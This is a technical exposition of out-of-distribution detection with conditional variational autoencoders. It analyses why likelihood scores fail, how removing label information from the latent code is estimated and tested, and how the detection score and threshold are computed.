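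Suppose the decoder's standard deviation is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A typical error of 0.1 per value lowers an image's log-likelihood by 0.5 nats for each of its 3,072 values, or 1,536 nats in total. For a smoother image with half the error, the reduction is 384 nats. The smoother image's log-likelihood is therefore 1,152 nats higher, as in the Gaussian example, because halving the error quarters the variance. A class-conditional decoder's score includes the same squared-error term.

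The Gaussian decoder cannot be the whole cause. The VAEs in the 2018 experiments used a categorical decoder, which gives a separate probability to each possible pixel value, and they still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the problem to the prior instead. A standard Gaussian has a single peak, while real datasets tend to form clusters. If the codes of two classes lie near $-3$ and $+3$ in some coordinate, an unfamiliar image with a code at 0 lies where there are no training data, yet its log prior density is 4.5 nats higher than theirs. They replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture and report lower likelihoods for OOD inputs on both standard dataset pairs. In a VAE, the prior probably matters less than the decoder because the code has far fewer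 coordinates than the image has pixels. Likelihood gaps of thousands of nats have to come mostly from reconstruction.

How often a VAE fails depends heavily on the test set. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports results for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST and scored by plain likelihood. The AUROC was 97.9% or higher on six of eight OOD datasets, including SVHN, CIFAR-10 and random noise. It was 63.0% on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and 16.5% on MNIST, where a random digit received a higher likelihood than a random clothing image about five times in six. Simple images evidently don't always receive high likelihood, because the AUROC was 100% on Omniglot, another set of handwritten characters. The average AUROC over all eight datasets is about 85%, even though the result on MNIST is far worse than chance.

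## Training a conditional VAE whose latent code leaves out the label

A plain VAE trained on clothing can give handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Che and colleagues argue that a conditional VAE avoids such failures if its latent code carries no information about the label. They support the claim with a theorem about an ideal model and an informal argument about OOD inputs. The theorem is correct but covers less than it seems to, and the informal argument has gaps.

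### The networks and the loss

The DVN has an encoder $q(z|x)$ and a decoder $p(x|z,y)$. For small colour images, the encoder's four convolutional layers compress 3,072 pixel values into a code of 128 numbers. The network embeds the label as a vector and joins it to the code. Four deconvolutional layers then expand the combined vector back into an image.

The detector uses the true label $y$ during training and the classifier's prediction $\hat y$ at test time. The encoder receives neither $y$ nor $\hat y$. Training doesn't involve the classifier, so one DVN can check any classifier that uses the same labels. Training also needs no OOD examples. The label can be a sentence, such as an image caption. To check captions, Che and colleagues compress each one into 128 numbers and use a latent code of 100 numbers.

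Training minimises the average, over labelled training images, of

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z,y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda\,\hat I(y;z).$$

The first two terms are the negative ELBO, with squared error for reconstruction. In the new last term, $\hat I(y;z)$ is a separate network's estimate of the mutual information between label and code, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight.

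The full loss in the paper's theoretical section, printed here, has the correct sign for that term in an implementation. The paper's equation 2 puts the term inside the same minus sign as the reconstruction term, so minimising it would push label information into the code, although the surrounding text makes clear that the aim is to remove it.

Withholding the label from the encoder barely lowers the ELBO on the training data. The ELBO reaches $\log p(x|y)$ only if $q(z|x)$ equals the posterior $p(z|x,y)$, which may depend on $y$. But a clear photograph of a cat is enough to identify its label, so a sufficiently flexible encoder can infer $y$ from $x$ and match this posterior.

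### How a decoder comes to ignore the label

A model with one-number "images" shows the fault that the penalty addresses. Cats are spread around $-3$ and trucks around $+3$, each with variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The label $y$ is $-1$ for a cat and $+1$ for a truck. Suppose the encoder has learned to output exactly the class, so that $z = y$ for every training input, and the decoder outputs a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean

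$$m(z,y) = 3wz + 3(1-w)y.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the decoder relies on the code. At $w=0$ it uses only the label, and at $w=1$ it ignores the label. Because $z=y$ throughout training, the mean is $-3$ for cats and $+3$ for trucks at every $w$, so the training loss doesn't depend on $w$.

Now suppose the classifier mislabels a cat at $-3$ as a truck. The encoder outputs $z=-1$ and the detector supplies $y=+1$, a pair that never occurs in training. The decoder's mean is $3-6w$, so the wrong label lowers the log-density by $18(1-w)^2$ nats. This drop is 18 nats when $w=0$, which is enough to catch the mistake, but zero when $w=1$, because the decoder then reproduces the cat perfectly despite the truck label.

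These decoders all have the same loss, so which one we get depends on how training proceeds. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero gives two identical signals equal weight, so it ends at $w = 0.5$, where the wrong label adds 4.5 nats to the loss. If nine coordinates of the code all repeat the class, the label gets only a tenth of the total weight, and the wrong label adds only 0.18 nats. A real code has 128 coordinates that could repeat the class.

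Image editing gives direct evidence of the fault. In *Adversarial Information Factorization*, Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) trained conditional VAEs on celebrity faces, with a label for whether the person was smiling. They encoded smiling faces, decoded them with the label set to "not smiling", and used an independent classifier to detect smiles in the results. Without a penalty on label information in the code, only 18.8% of the decoded faces were classified as not smiling. With the label set to "smiling", 81.3% were classified as smiling. The two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the decoder produced the same face for both labels.

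An adversarial penalty much like the DVN's raised the share of faces that stopped smiling from 18.8% to 81.3%. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test used very few images. With a deeper network, the penalty raised the share from 28% to 98%. Unlike the DVN, these models also included a network that judged whether the decoded faces looked real, but the experiment still measures whether the output changes when only the label changes, which a detector needs.

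The ordinary VAE loss already discourages label information in the code, though only weakly. Since the code depends on the label only through the image, the average KL term over the training data splits into

$$I(y;z) + I(x;z|y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes over the training set. With ten equally common classes, $I(y;z)$ is at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. For a decoder with a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the typical error per pixel value from 0.1000 to 0.0999 saves 3.1 nats. Training will therefore leave the class in the code if doing so helps reconstruction even slightly. The extra term in the DVN's loss raises the price.

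### What label independence guarantees

Let $p_d(x,y)$ be the distribution of the labelled training data, and let $q(x,y,z) = p_d(x,y)\,q(z|x)$ be the joint distribution of images, labels and codes. Call the decoder perfect if $p(x|y,z) = q(x|y,z)$. For any label and code, a perfect decoder gives exactly the distribution of images that have that label and that code. The main part of the theorem says that if $I(y;z)=0$ and the decoder is perfect, then

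$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z)}\big[p(x|y,z)\big] = p_d(x|y).$$

The proof takes four steps:

$$\int q(z)\,p(x|y,z)\,dz = \int q(z)\,q(x|y,z)\,dz = \int q(z|y)\,q(x|y,z)\,dz = \int q(x,z|y)\,dz = p_d(x|y).$$

The first step uses the perfect decoder. The second uses the independence of $z$ and $y$, which makes $q(z)$ and $q(z|y)$ the same distribution. The third applies the product rule, and the last integrates out the code.

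The theorem holds for any encoder whose codes carry no label information. Che and colleagues point out that this includes an encoder that sends every image to zero. The decoder would then have to produce the full variety of cat photographs from the label "cat" alone. A decoder that outputs one image plus Gaussian noise cannot do this, and would output a blurred average cat. In practice the code must carry pose, colour and background, and the theorem depends mostly on the condition that the decoder is perfect. That condition also already covers OOD inputs, because a perfect decoder gives no density to images that the training distribution cannot produce.

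Removing the label from the latent code can make decoding harder. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses nearly the same design as a baseline, with an encoder that does not receive the label and an adversary that removes it from the code. The paper calls this design suboptimal because the decoder has to recover everything correlated with the label from the label alone, which is a single number.

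In principle, the code can leave out the label without losing other information about the image, because it can describe each image relative to its class. In the one-number example, the deviation from the class average has the same distribution for cats and trucks, and the deviation and the label together determine the input exactly. But to compute the deviation, the encoder must first identify the class and then keep information about the class out of the code.

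### The bias when label information remains

The theorem's proof also shows what happens when some label information remains. Because the encoder does not use $y$, Bayes' rule gives $q(x|y,z) = p_d(x|y)\,q(z|x)/q(z|y)$. Averaging this over $q(z)$ gives

$$\int q(z)\,q(x|y,z)\,dz = p_d(x|y)\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\frac{q(z)}{q(z|y)}\right].$$

Even with a perfect decoder, the result is the true density multiplied by a bias factor. This factor is an average of the ratio $p(y)/q(y|z)$, where $q(y|z)$ is the probability of the label given the code. The ratio is small when the code makes the label $y$ likely and large when it makes $y$ unlikely. With ten equally common classes, the ratio is never below 1/10, so the bias lowers a log-score by at most 2.3 nats. However, it can raise a log-score without limit, and it does so most for inputs whose code contradicts their label.

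Substituting $p_d(x|y) = p_d(x)\,p_d(y|x)/p(y)$ shows what the score turns into:

$$p_d(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\frac{p_d(y|x)}{q(y|z)}\right].$$

If the code contains as much information about the label as the image does, the ratio is 1 and the score is $p_d(x)$ for every label, so the detector reduces to Bishop's rule.

In the earlier example, the altered cat has a one-in-a-million chance of being a truck. The gap between the right and wrong labels is the full 13.8 nats only if the code is independent of the label. If the probability of "truck" given the code alone is one in ten thousand, the gap shrinks to 4.6 nats, and if it is one in a million, the gap disappears.

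Independence is not the only way to remove this bias. Averaging over $q(z|y)$, the distribution of codes for class $y$ alone, gives

$$\int q(z|y)\,q(x|y,z)\,dz = \int q(x,z|y)\,dz = p_d(x|y),$$

which makes no use of independence. With ten classes, one could fit a separate density to the codes of each class and drop the penalty. This would also lower the score of many wrong labels, since a cat's code would be rare among the codes of trucks. It would not work for captions, where nearly every label is unique.

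Fitting a separate density for each class cannot train the decoder on label-code pairs that never occur. If the code reveals the class, a cat's code with the label "truck" lies outside the training data, both for the decoder and for the density fitted to truck codes. If the label and code are independent, $q(y,z) = p(y)\,q(z)$, so every region of common codes occurs with every label, and training determines what the decoder does with a wrong label. The penalty therefore matters mainly for wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, where the theorem provides little information.

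### Why an OOD input should score low

For those inputs, Che and colleagues offer an informal argument. They also use it to explain why their model should escape the high likelihoods that Glow gives to unfamiliar images. It runs as follows:

1. The encoder sends an OOD input $x$, to which the classifier has given the label $y$, to some code $z$. Nobody can predict which.
2. If $z$ is rare among training codes, so that $q(z)$ is low, the density of the code makes the score low.
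3. If $z$ is common, the pair $(z,y)$ looks like a training pair, because code and label are independent.
4. Given such a pair, the decoder produces an in-distribution image $x'$ of class $y$.
5. Since $x$ is OOD and $x'$ is not, the reconstruction must be bad, which makes the score low.

(The paper calls both low-scoring terms "a large negative number". That is correct for a log-likelihood, but in the loss to which the paper refers the same terms are large and positive.)

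The argument works well for a familiar input with a wrong label. In the one-number example, suppose the code is the deviation from the class average and the classifier again labels an input at $-3$ as a truck. If the encoder treats the input as a cat, the code is 0, which is common. The decoder adds this 0 to the truck average and returns $+3$, far from the input. If the alteration also makes the encoder treat the input as a truck, the code is $-6$. The decoder then reproduces the input exactly, but the code's log-density is 18 nats below the peak.

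OOD inputs are harder, because each step from the second onwards needs something that training does not provide.

Rare codes must get a low density, but the KL term in the loss cannot ensure this because it compares codes with the Gaussian prior $p(z)$ and not with $q(z)$. Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation implies that when the training codes form two clusters at $-3$ and $+3$, the prior gives an unfamiliar code at 0 a higher density than a code at 3. If the clusters are equal and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the log density under $q(z)$ is 17.3 nats lower at 0 than at 3. The detector therefore needs $q(z)$ itself. Che and colleagues call it "easily computable", but they estimate it with another network, trained on the codes of training images and samples from the prior. Training does not constrain that network's output where neither source supplies examples.

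**As with images, a code can have high density but lie outside the typical set.** If the training codes follow a 128-dimensional standard Gaussian, a code at the centre has a log-density 64 nats above the average, yet training images almost never produce a code there. If the encoder maps an OOD image there, the high density of its code raises the score. The pair $(z,y)$ is also unlike any training pair, so we can't predict what the decoder will output.

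The decoder may produce images unlike those it was trained on. The loss trains it to rebuild training images from their own codes but doesn't constrain its output for other codes. Two random codes in 128 dimensions typically lie about 16 units apart, farther than either lies from the centre, so even an ordinary test photograph has a code some way from every training code. The decoder can still rebuild such a photograph because it has learned to combine edges, colours and shapes in new ways, and it may be able to rebuild unfamiliar pictures made of the same parts for the same reason.

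Removing the label from the code may not take that ability away. With ten classes, the penalty can remove at most 2.3 nats of label information, but the code carries about 89 nats of information about the image if its 128 coordinates are independent and each has variance 1 over the training set and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a given image.

A reconstruction can show the wrong object without leaving a large error. The score has to fall below a threshold set by ordinary images, and textured photographs already leave large errors. A plain OOD picture may therefore leave a smaller error when the decoder reconstructs it as a plain-looking aeroplane, even though a person would immediately see that the two pictures differ.

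The balance between the two parts of the score also matters. Che and colleagues describe a decoder variance of 1 as the usual assumption. With that variance and pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.1 per value lowers the score by 15 nats, and an error of 0.2 lowers it by 61. An OOD image with twice the usual error would therefore lose 46 nats more than a typical image, which is less than the 64 it could gain from a code near the centre.

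### Autoencoders that reconstruct unfamiliar inputs

The simplest demonstrations support Che and colleagues' view that decoders rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested on 10,001 images, one of which showed a shoe. The shoe had the largest reconstruction error, 0.062. But this is only one image, and a shoe contains large filled areas that a network trained on pen strokes would not have learned to draw.

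Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that the error can also be zero arbitrarily far from the training data. Their proof concerns linear autoencoders. The best linear autoencoder with a $d$-dimensional code projects each input onto the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most. Let the columns of $V$ be these directions, at right angles and of length 1, so that $V^\top V = I$. The reconstruction of an input $a$, written as a row, is $aVV^\top$. For any input of the form $a = cV^\top$,

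$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a.$$

The reconstruction is perfect however large $c$ is. If the training points lie on the diagonal between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the point $(1000,1000)$ has zero error, while $(0.5,0.6)$, which is near the training data, has a squared error of 0.005.

Many non-linear networks behave similarly. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so a network built from them becomes linear far enough from the data, where no more units switch on or off. In two-dimensional experiments, Bouman and Heskes found areas well outside the training data where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off, mostly avoided this, but they reconstructed points between two clusters too well.

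They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional code on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They scanned the code space, decoded each point and passed the result through the autoencoder again. One point outside the region of the training codes decoded to a shape that shares features with the digits but resembles none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 produced a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest training error was 1.61.

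These images are not a representative sample of the inputs a detector will receive. The decoder generated them, so it is unsurprising that the same network can encode and reconstruct them. The effect also varied with the choice of digits and the random initial weights, and sometimes such a region disappeared after one training epoch and returned after the next. The experiment proves that well-reconstructed anomalies exist, but it does not measure how often they occur. The variation is also a problem for anyone relying on the detector, because one cannot tell from the training data whether a particular network has such regions.

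A DVN has defences that these autoencoders lack. A reasonable estimate of $q(z)$ should flag the point $(1000,1000)$, because its code would be extremely distant. Label independence should also help with the mixture of 0 and 1, because it removes the border between classes in code space and makes the decoder draw one digit or the other. Bouman and Heskes doubt that checks on the latent code always work, since anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data. One earlier explanation they review is that unfamiliar images may be easy to reconstruct because they share low-level features with the training images. This bears closely on the DVN, because a code without the label can still contain those features.

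The problem is well enough known that *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality. There is also evidence of the problem in VAEs. Those that Nalisnick and colleagues tested in 2018 gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they are very unlikely to have reconstructed the house numbers badly.

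Those VAEs received no labels, however. Che and colleagues report that their penalty raises the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers from 84.7% to 99.2%, a large effect for a term that removes so little information from the code. A decoder forced to rely on the label may draw the features of an aeroplane or a truck over whatever the code describes, which would spoil the reconstruction of a house number.

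## Removing label information from the latent code and checking the result

These arguments assume that the trained encoder leaves the label out of the code. Computing $I(y;z)$ exactly would require the density of the codes in every class, which nobody knows for a code of 128 numbers. The DVN therefore trains a small network to estimate $I(y;z)$, but the estimate can be low even when the code still contains the label.

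### The softplus estimator

The network $T(y,z)$ takes a label and a code and outputs a single number. It learns to tell true pairs, in which the label and the code come from the same image, from shuffled pairs, in which they come from different images. If label and code are independent, both kinds of pair follow the same distribution and no network can tell them apart. Che and colleagues use a network with two fully connected layers and define the estimate as

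$$\hat I(y;z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)}\big[-s_+(-T(y,z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y)p(z)}\big[s_+(T(y,z))\big],$$

where $s_+(t)=\log(1+e^t)$ is the softplus function. If we read $1/(1+e^{-T})$ as the probability that the network gives to "true pair", the formula adds the average log-probability of the right answer on true pairs to the same average on shuffled pairs. It comes from *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), which notes that it amounts to binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a two-way classifier.

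A training step runs as follows:

1. Encode a batch of labelled images and draw one code for each, which gives the true pairs.
2. Shuffle the labels within the batch, which gives the shuffled pairs.
3. Adjust $T$ to raise $\hat I$.
4. Hold $T$ fixed and adjust the encoder and decoder to lower the full loss, which includes $\lambda\hat I$.

For a given encoder, the best possible $T$ is $\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)p(z)}$. Under independence this is 0 everywhere, so the network gives every pair a 50% chance of being true and $\hat I = 2\log\tfrac12 = -2\log 2$, or about $-1.39$. Therefore, $\hat I$ is not an estimate of mutual information in nats. The table compares $\hat I$ with mutual information for ten equally common classes, when the code only indicates a class and its errors are spread evenly across the other nine.

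| Code names the right class | $I(y;z)$ in nats | Best value of $\hat I$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 | −1.386 |
| 30% | 0.154 | −1.321 |
| 50% | 0.511 | −1.183 |
| 90% | 1.758 | −0.650 |
| 100% | 2.303 | −0.335 |

A code that is right 30% of the time raises the best value by only 0.065. This increase is less than two standard errors for a batch of 100 images, so it is easy to miss in a training log.

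The best value of $\hat I$ equals $2\,\mathrm{JS} - 2\log 2$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between true and shuffled pairs, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their even mixture $M$. Expanding the logarithms gives

$$I(y;z) = 2\,\mathrm{JS} + 2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M\,\|\,p(y)p(z)\big).$$

The last term is never negative, so $\hat I + 2\log 2$ is a lower bound on the mutual information.

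### Why a low estimate proves little

A poor $T$ makes the estimate too low. For example, a $T$ that outputs 0 for every pair gives $-1.39$, the value for perfect independence, even if the label can be read directly from the code. Because the estimate is a lower bound, it can show that the code contains at least a certain amount of label information, but it can't rule out that the code contains more.

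A lower bound is the right guarantee for maximising information. *Learning Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information Estimation* (2019) uses the estimator to do this and explains that the precise value of the information does not matter for maximisation. The DVN uses the estimator to minimise information, as does *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021), which calls the formula a lower bound. In *CLUB*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) consider lower bounds unsuitable for minimisation.

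Training makes the problem worse, because gradient descent changes the encoder in any way that lowers the estimate, including ways that only make the label harder to detect with the current $T$.

For ten equally common classes, the true mutual information is at most 3.3 times the value of $\hat I + 2\log 2$ that a perfect $T$ reaches, so with such a $T$, driving the estimate to its floor would remove the label. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) proposes a new bound linking the two divergences. A better bound makes the estimate easier to interpret, but it cannot correct for label information that $T$ has missed.

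### Other penalties

The most common alternative replaces $T$ with a classifier $r(y|z)$ that predicts the label from the code. Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, did this to edit photographs of faces. Their classifier learns to predict attributes such as glasses from the code, while the encoder learns to make it predict the opposite. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) adds a similar classifier to a VAE. The method relies on the bound

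$$I(y;z) \;\ge\; H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log r(y|z)\big],$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label. This is another lower bound, so a weak classifier hides leakage just as a weak $T$ does. It also needs a fixed list of labels. $T$ takes the label as an input, so it can handle captions as well.

CLUB was meant to supply the missing upper bound. It is the difference between two averages:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)}\big[\log p(y|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y)p(z)}\big[\log p(y|z)\big].$$

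With the exact $p(y|z)$, this estimate is never less than $I(y;z)$, but it can be much larger. For two classes and a code whose sign matches the class nine times in ten, it gives 0.88 nats when the true value is 0.37. In a DVN, $p(y|z)$ is unknown, so a network has to learn it, and Cheng and colleagues state that the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They prove that it is still an upper bound if the learned distribution is closer to the true pairs than to the shuffled ones, and that otherwise its error is no larger than the network's error. But if the network has learned nothing and gives every label the same probability, the estimate is exactly zero. CLUB therefore depends on a well-trained helper network as much as the lower bounds do.

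CLUB may still train better than the other estimators. Cheng and colleagues transferred a digit classifier from plain digits to digits on photographic backgrounds, using each estimator to separate information about the digit from information about the dataset. CLUB reached 94.6% accuracy, and the best lower bound reached 88.4%. Two other upper bounds reached only about 76%, so being an upper bound does not by itself explain CLUB's result.

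Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, need no helper network. Because the code depends on the label only through the image, they can write

$$I(y;z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z,y)\big] - H(x|y).$$

The first term penalizes all information in the code, and the second reduces the penalty for information that helps reconstruction. The decoder already has the label, so repeating it in the code increases the penalty and should not improve reconstruction. A poor decoder makes this bound too high, which is safer than making it too low because it overestimates the label information in the code. However, $H(x|y)$ is an unknown constant, so the bound can guide training but cannot measure how much label information is left.

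The penalty may also have less effect than it appears to. If the aggregated posterior $q(z)$ already matches the prior, the total loss is $1+\lambda$ times the ordinary conditional VAE loss, so $\lambda$ changes only the scale. In practice, Moyer and colleagues replace the divergence from $q(z)$ with an average divergence over pairs of images, which has a closed form for Gaussian codes. For codes with variance 1 overall and a standard deviation of 0.5 per image, that average is 3.0 nats per coordinate, while the exact divergence is 0.69. The practical version therefore does add pressure, but it penalizes all information about the image, not only information about the label.

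Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, compare the distributions of codes directly. Their penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the squared distance between the average features of the codes in two groups:

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\psi(z)\,|\,y=0] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(z)\,|\,y=1]\big\|^2.$$

With more than two classes, they compare the codes from each class with the codes from all classes together. A Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2}$ supplies the features $\psi$ implicitly, and with unlimited data the penalty is zero only if the distributions are identical. The kernel's width matters a great deal in high dimensions. With $\gamma=1$, the kernel value for two typical DVN codes, about 16 units apart, is $e^{-256}$, so the penalty has almost no gradient.

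| Penalty | Relation to $I(y;z)$ | What it needs | Cost for a batch of $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator $T$ (Che and colleagues) | Lower bound, after adding $2\log 2$ | Adversary network | $N$ |
| Label classifier (Lample and colleagues) | Lower bound | Adversary network, fixed list of labels | $N$ |
| CLUB (Cheng and colleagues) | Upper bound if the learned $p(y\vert z)$ is good enough | Helper network, retrained at every step | $N^2$, or $N$ with sampling |
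| Closed form (Moyer and colleagues) | Upper bound, up to an unknown constant | Good decoder | $N^2$ |
| Kernel matching (Louizos and colleagues) | No bound in nats | Suitable kernel width | $N^2$, or $N$ with random features |

### Probing the frozen encoder

Training with a penalty from the table does not prove that the penalty removed the label information from $z$. Che and colleagues take the improvement in detection as a sign that their penalty removed enough of it, but the penalty could also improve detection in other ways, for example by making the code coarser. A direct test is to freeze the encoder, train new classifiers, called probes, to predict $y$ from $z$, and compare their accuracy on held-out images with chance. Because the encoder no longer changes, a probe can train to convergence.

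Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, show why the adversary's own score is not enough to confirm that information has been removed. They trained networks on tweets to predict, for instance, whether the mood was positive, while an adversary removed information about the writer's race, gender or age. Every attribute was split evenly, so chance was 50%. In the mood task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same codes, reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% for an encoder trained without an adversary. The 56.0% rose to 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Across the four combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 56.0% and 63.1%, while the adversaries stayed near 50%.

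Elazar and Goldberg also tried stronger adversaries, using hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger penalty weights and several adversaries at once. These changes helped somewhat, but no setting removed the information completely. Five adversaries lowered the figure for race in the mood task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task failed to train. These experiments used text encoders, so the percentages may not carry over to images, but the DVN uses the same kind of adversarial training.

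How much label information a probe finds in a code can depend on how strong the probe is. Moyer and colleagues tested codes of census records for information about gender. Always guessing the majority gives 67.5% accuracy. For the method of Louizos and colleagues, logistic regression reproduced the much lower leakage reported in the original paper, but a new neural network reached 88.2%. The neural network reached 88.8% on codes from an adversarial method and 77.6% on codes from Moyer and colleagues' own method, which is better but still about ten points above the baseline.

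A simple probe can miss all the label information in a code, even when the code determines the class exactly. For example, suppose the code has two coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the class depends on whether their signs agree. The best logistic regression gives both classes a probability of 50% for every code, but a network with one hidden layer easily learns the rule.

It is sensible to start with logistic regression, then try networks with one, two and three hidden layers and a different kind of model, such as a random forest. More flexible models do not always recover more information. Louizos and colleagues tried to remove the direction of the light, which had five possible values, from the latent code of face photographs. Logistic regression still recovered it 56.5% of the time and a random forest only 43.5%, both well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common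 directions. They also report that sampling the code instead of using the encoder's mean helps to hide the information, so the probe should receive the same kind of code as the decoder.

The bound for label classifiers converts a probe's result into nats. For ten balanced classes $H(y)=\log 10$, so

$$I(y;z) \;\ge\; 2.303 - \text{held-out cross-entropy}.$$

If a probe has a cross-entropy of 2.10, the code carries at least 0.20 nats about the label. A cross-entropy above 2.303 doesn't establish whether the code carries label information, and often means that the probe is overconfident. If only the accuracy is available, the table of code values above gives the minimum, which is 0.154 nats for a probe that is right 30% of the time.

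A small average can conceal large leaks in a few codes. With two balanced classes, an accuracy of 56% implies only 0.007 nats. If 1% of images had codes that revealed their class completely and the rest revealed nothing, the average over ten classes would be only 0.023 nats, but the detector would lose the benefit of the label on those images. Something similar may have happened with the tweets. Those that the probes classified consistently contained rarer words than the others, and Elazar and Goldberg suspect that training had updated the encoder's representation of such words too seldom to remove the information the probes used.

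### Swapping the label

A probe tests the code but not how the decoder uses it. In the one-number example, a decoder that uses only the label works properly even though the code repeats the class. To test the decoder, we can adapt Creswell and colleagues' experiment with smiling faces to a DVN. We decode each held-out image with each of the nine wrong labels and classify the results with an independent classifier. If the decoder uses the label, the classifier should predict the new class about as often as it predicts the true class when the label is correct. We need the comparison with correct labels because a classifier can misclassify blurry reconstructions.

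Lample and colleagues ran a test of this kind after every pass through the data and used it, together with the reconstruction error, to choose among models. They also had people judge the final images, who saw the intended attribute in 97.1% of images with a swapped smile, 76.6% with swapped glasses and 66.2% with a swapped mouth position, so success on one attribute does not guarantee success on another. Moyer and colleagues kept the code of a handwritten digit and changed its label. The slant and thickness usually carried over to the new digit, but some styles did not transfer between curved and straight digits.

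### What a strong penalty costs

If the checks fail, the first thing to try is a larger $\lambda$. Lample and colleagues warn that too large a weight limits how much the code can contain about the image and produces blurry pictures, while too small a weight lets the decoder ignore the label. The encoder can remove label information more easily by discarding detail than by describing the image relative to its class. For example, if aeroplanes mostly have blue backgrounds, the encoder can remove that clue by dropping the background, which spoils the reconstruction.

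The right weight $\lambda$ depends on the decoder's assumed variance. For ten classes, the best value of $\hat I$ can fall by at most 1.05, so with $\lambda=100$ the penalty can outweigh an increase of up to 105 nats in reconstruction loss. If the decoder's standard deviation is 0.1, this allows the typical error per pixel value to rise from 0.100 to 0.103. If its variance is 1, the error can rise from 0.10 to 0.28, which would ruin the picture. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another implementation is therefore of little use unless the variance is the same.

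Poor reconstruction of ordinary images also harms detection because the threshold then has to drop. Lample and colleagues reduced the damage by starting the weight at zero and raising it slowly over the first 500,000 training steps. They call this schedule critical because without it even a small weight disturbed the encoder too much.

### Label independence and disentanglement

Che and colleagues call their penalty a disentanglement constraint, but "disentangled" more often describes a code in which each coordinate captures one factor of variation, such as size or rotation, and the coordinates are independent of one another. The best-known method for learning such a code, the beta-VAE, multiplies the KL term of the ordinary VAE loss by a number $\beta$ greater than 1 and uses no labels.

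A code can be disentangled without being independent of the label, and independent of the label without being disentangled. For example, a code that holds the class in one coordinate and size, rotation and colour in the rest can be perfectly disentangled and still reveal the label. If two coordinates both hold the brightness of the image, and brightness is unrelated to class, the code is independent of the label but not disentangled. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, by Creager, Madras and colleagues, uses disentanglement to learn codes that a user can modify afterwards to satisfy fairness criteria for several sensitive attributes. A DVN does not need to separate size from rotation, because its decoder receives the whole code.

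Raising $\beta$ in a conditional VAE discourages label information in $z$, since $I(y;z)$ is part of the KL term. But it also increases the penalty on information about pose, colour and background by the same factor, and the decoder can get that information only from $z$.

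## Computing the score and setting the threshold

The ELBO that trains a DVN is a poor detection score because it can lie well below $\log p(x|y)$, and because it compares codes with the Gaussian prior $p(z)$ although the decoder learned from codes distributed as $q(z)$. At test time, Che and colleagues therefore average over many codes and replace the prior with an estimate of $q(z)$. The result still depends heavily on the decoder's variance, the label used and the threshold.

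### From input to decision

The detector handles each input $x$ as follows:

1. Run the classifier and take its most probable label $\hat y$.
2. Run the encoder on $x$ to get a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate of the code.
3. Draw $k$ codes $z_1,\dots,z_k$ from that Gaussian. The DVN uses $k=100$.
4. Run the decoder on each code together with $\hat y$, and compute the importance weight
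$$w_i = \frac{q(z_i)\,p(x|z_i,\hat y)}{q(z_i|x)}.$$
5. Average the weights and take the logarithm, which gives the score $\log\frac1k\sum_i w_i$.
6. Accept $x$ if the score is at least $\delta$, and reject it otherwise.

The numerator is large when the code is common and the decoder reproduces $x$ well from it. The denominator corrects for drawing the codes from the encoder's distribution instead of from $q(z)$.

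The weights are often too small for a computer to store, because double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $e^{-745}$ to zero and an image's density can easily be smaller. An implementation should therefore keep $\log w_i$, subtract the largest of these values before exponentiating, and add it back at the end.

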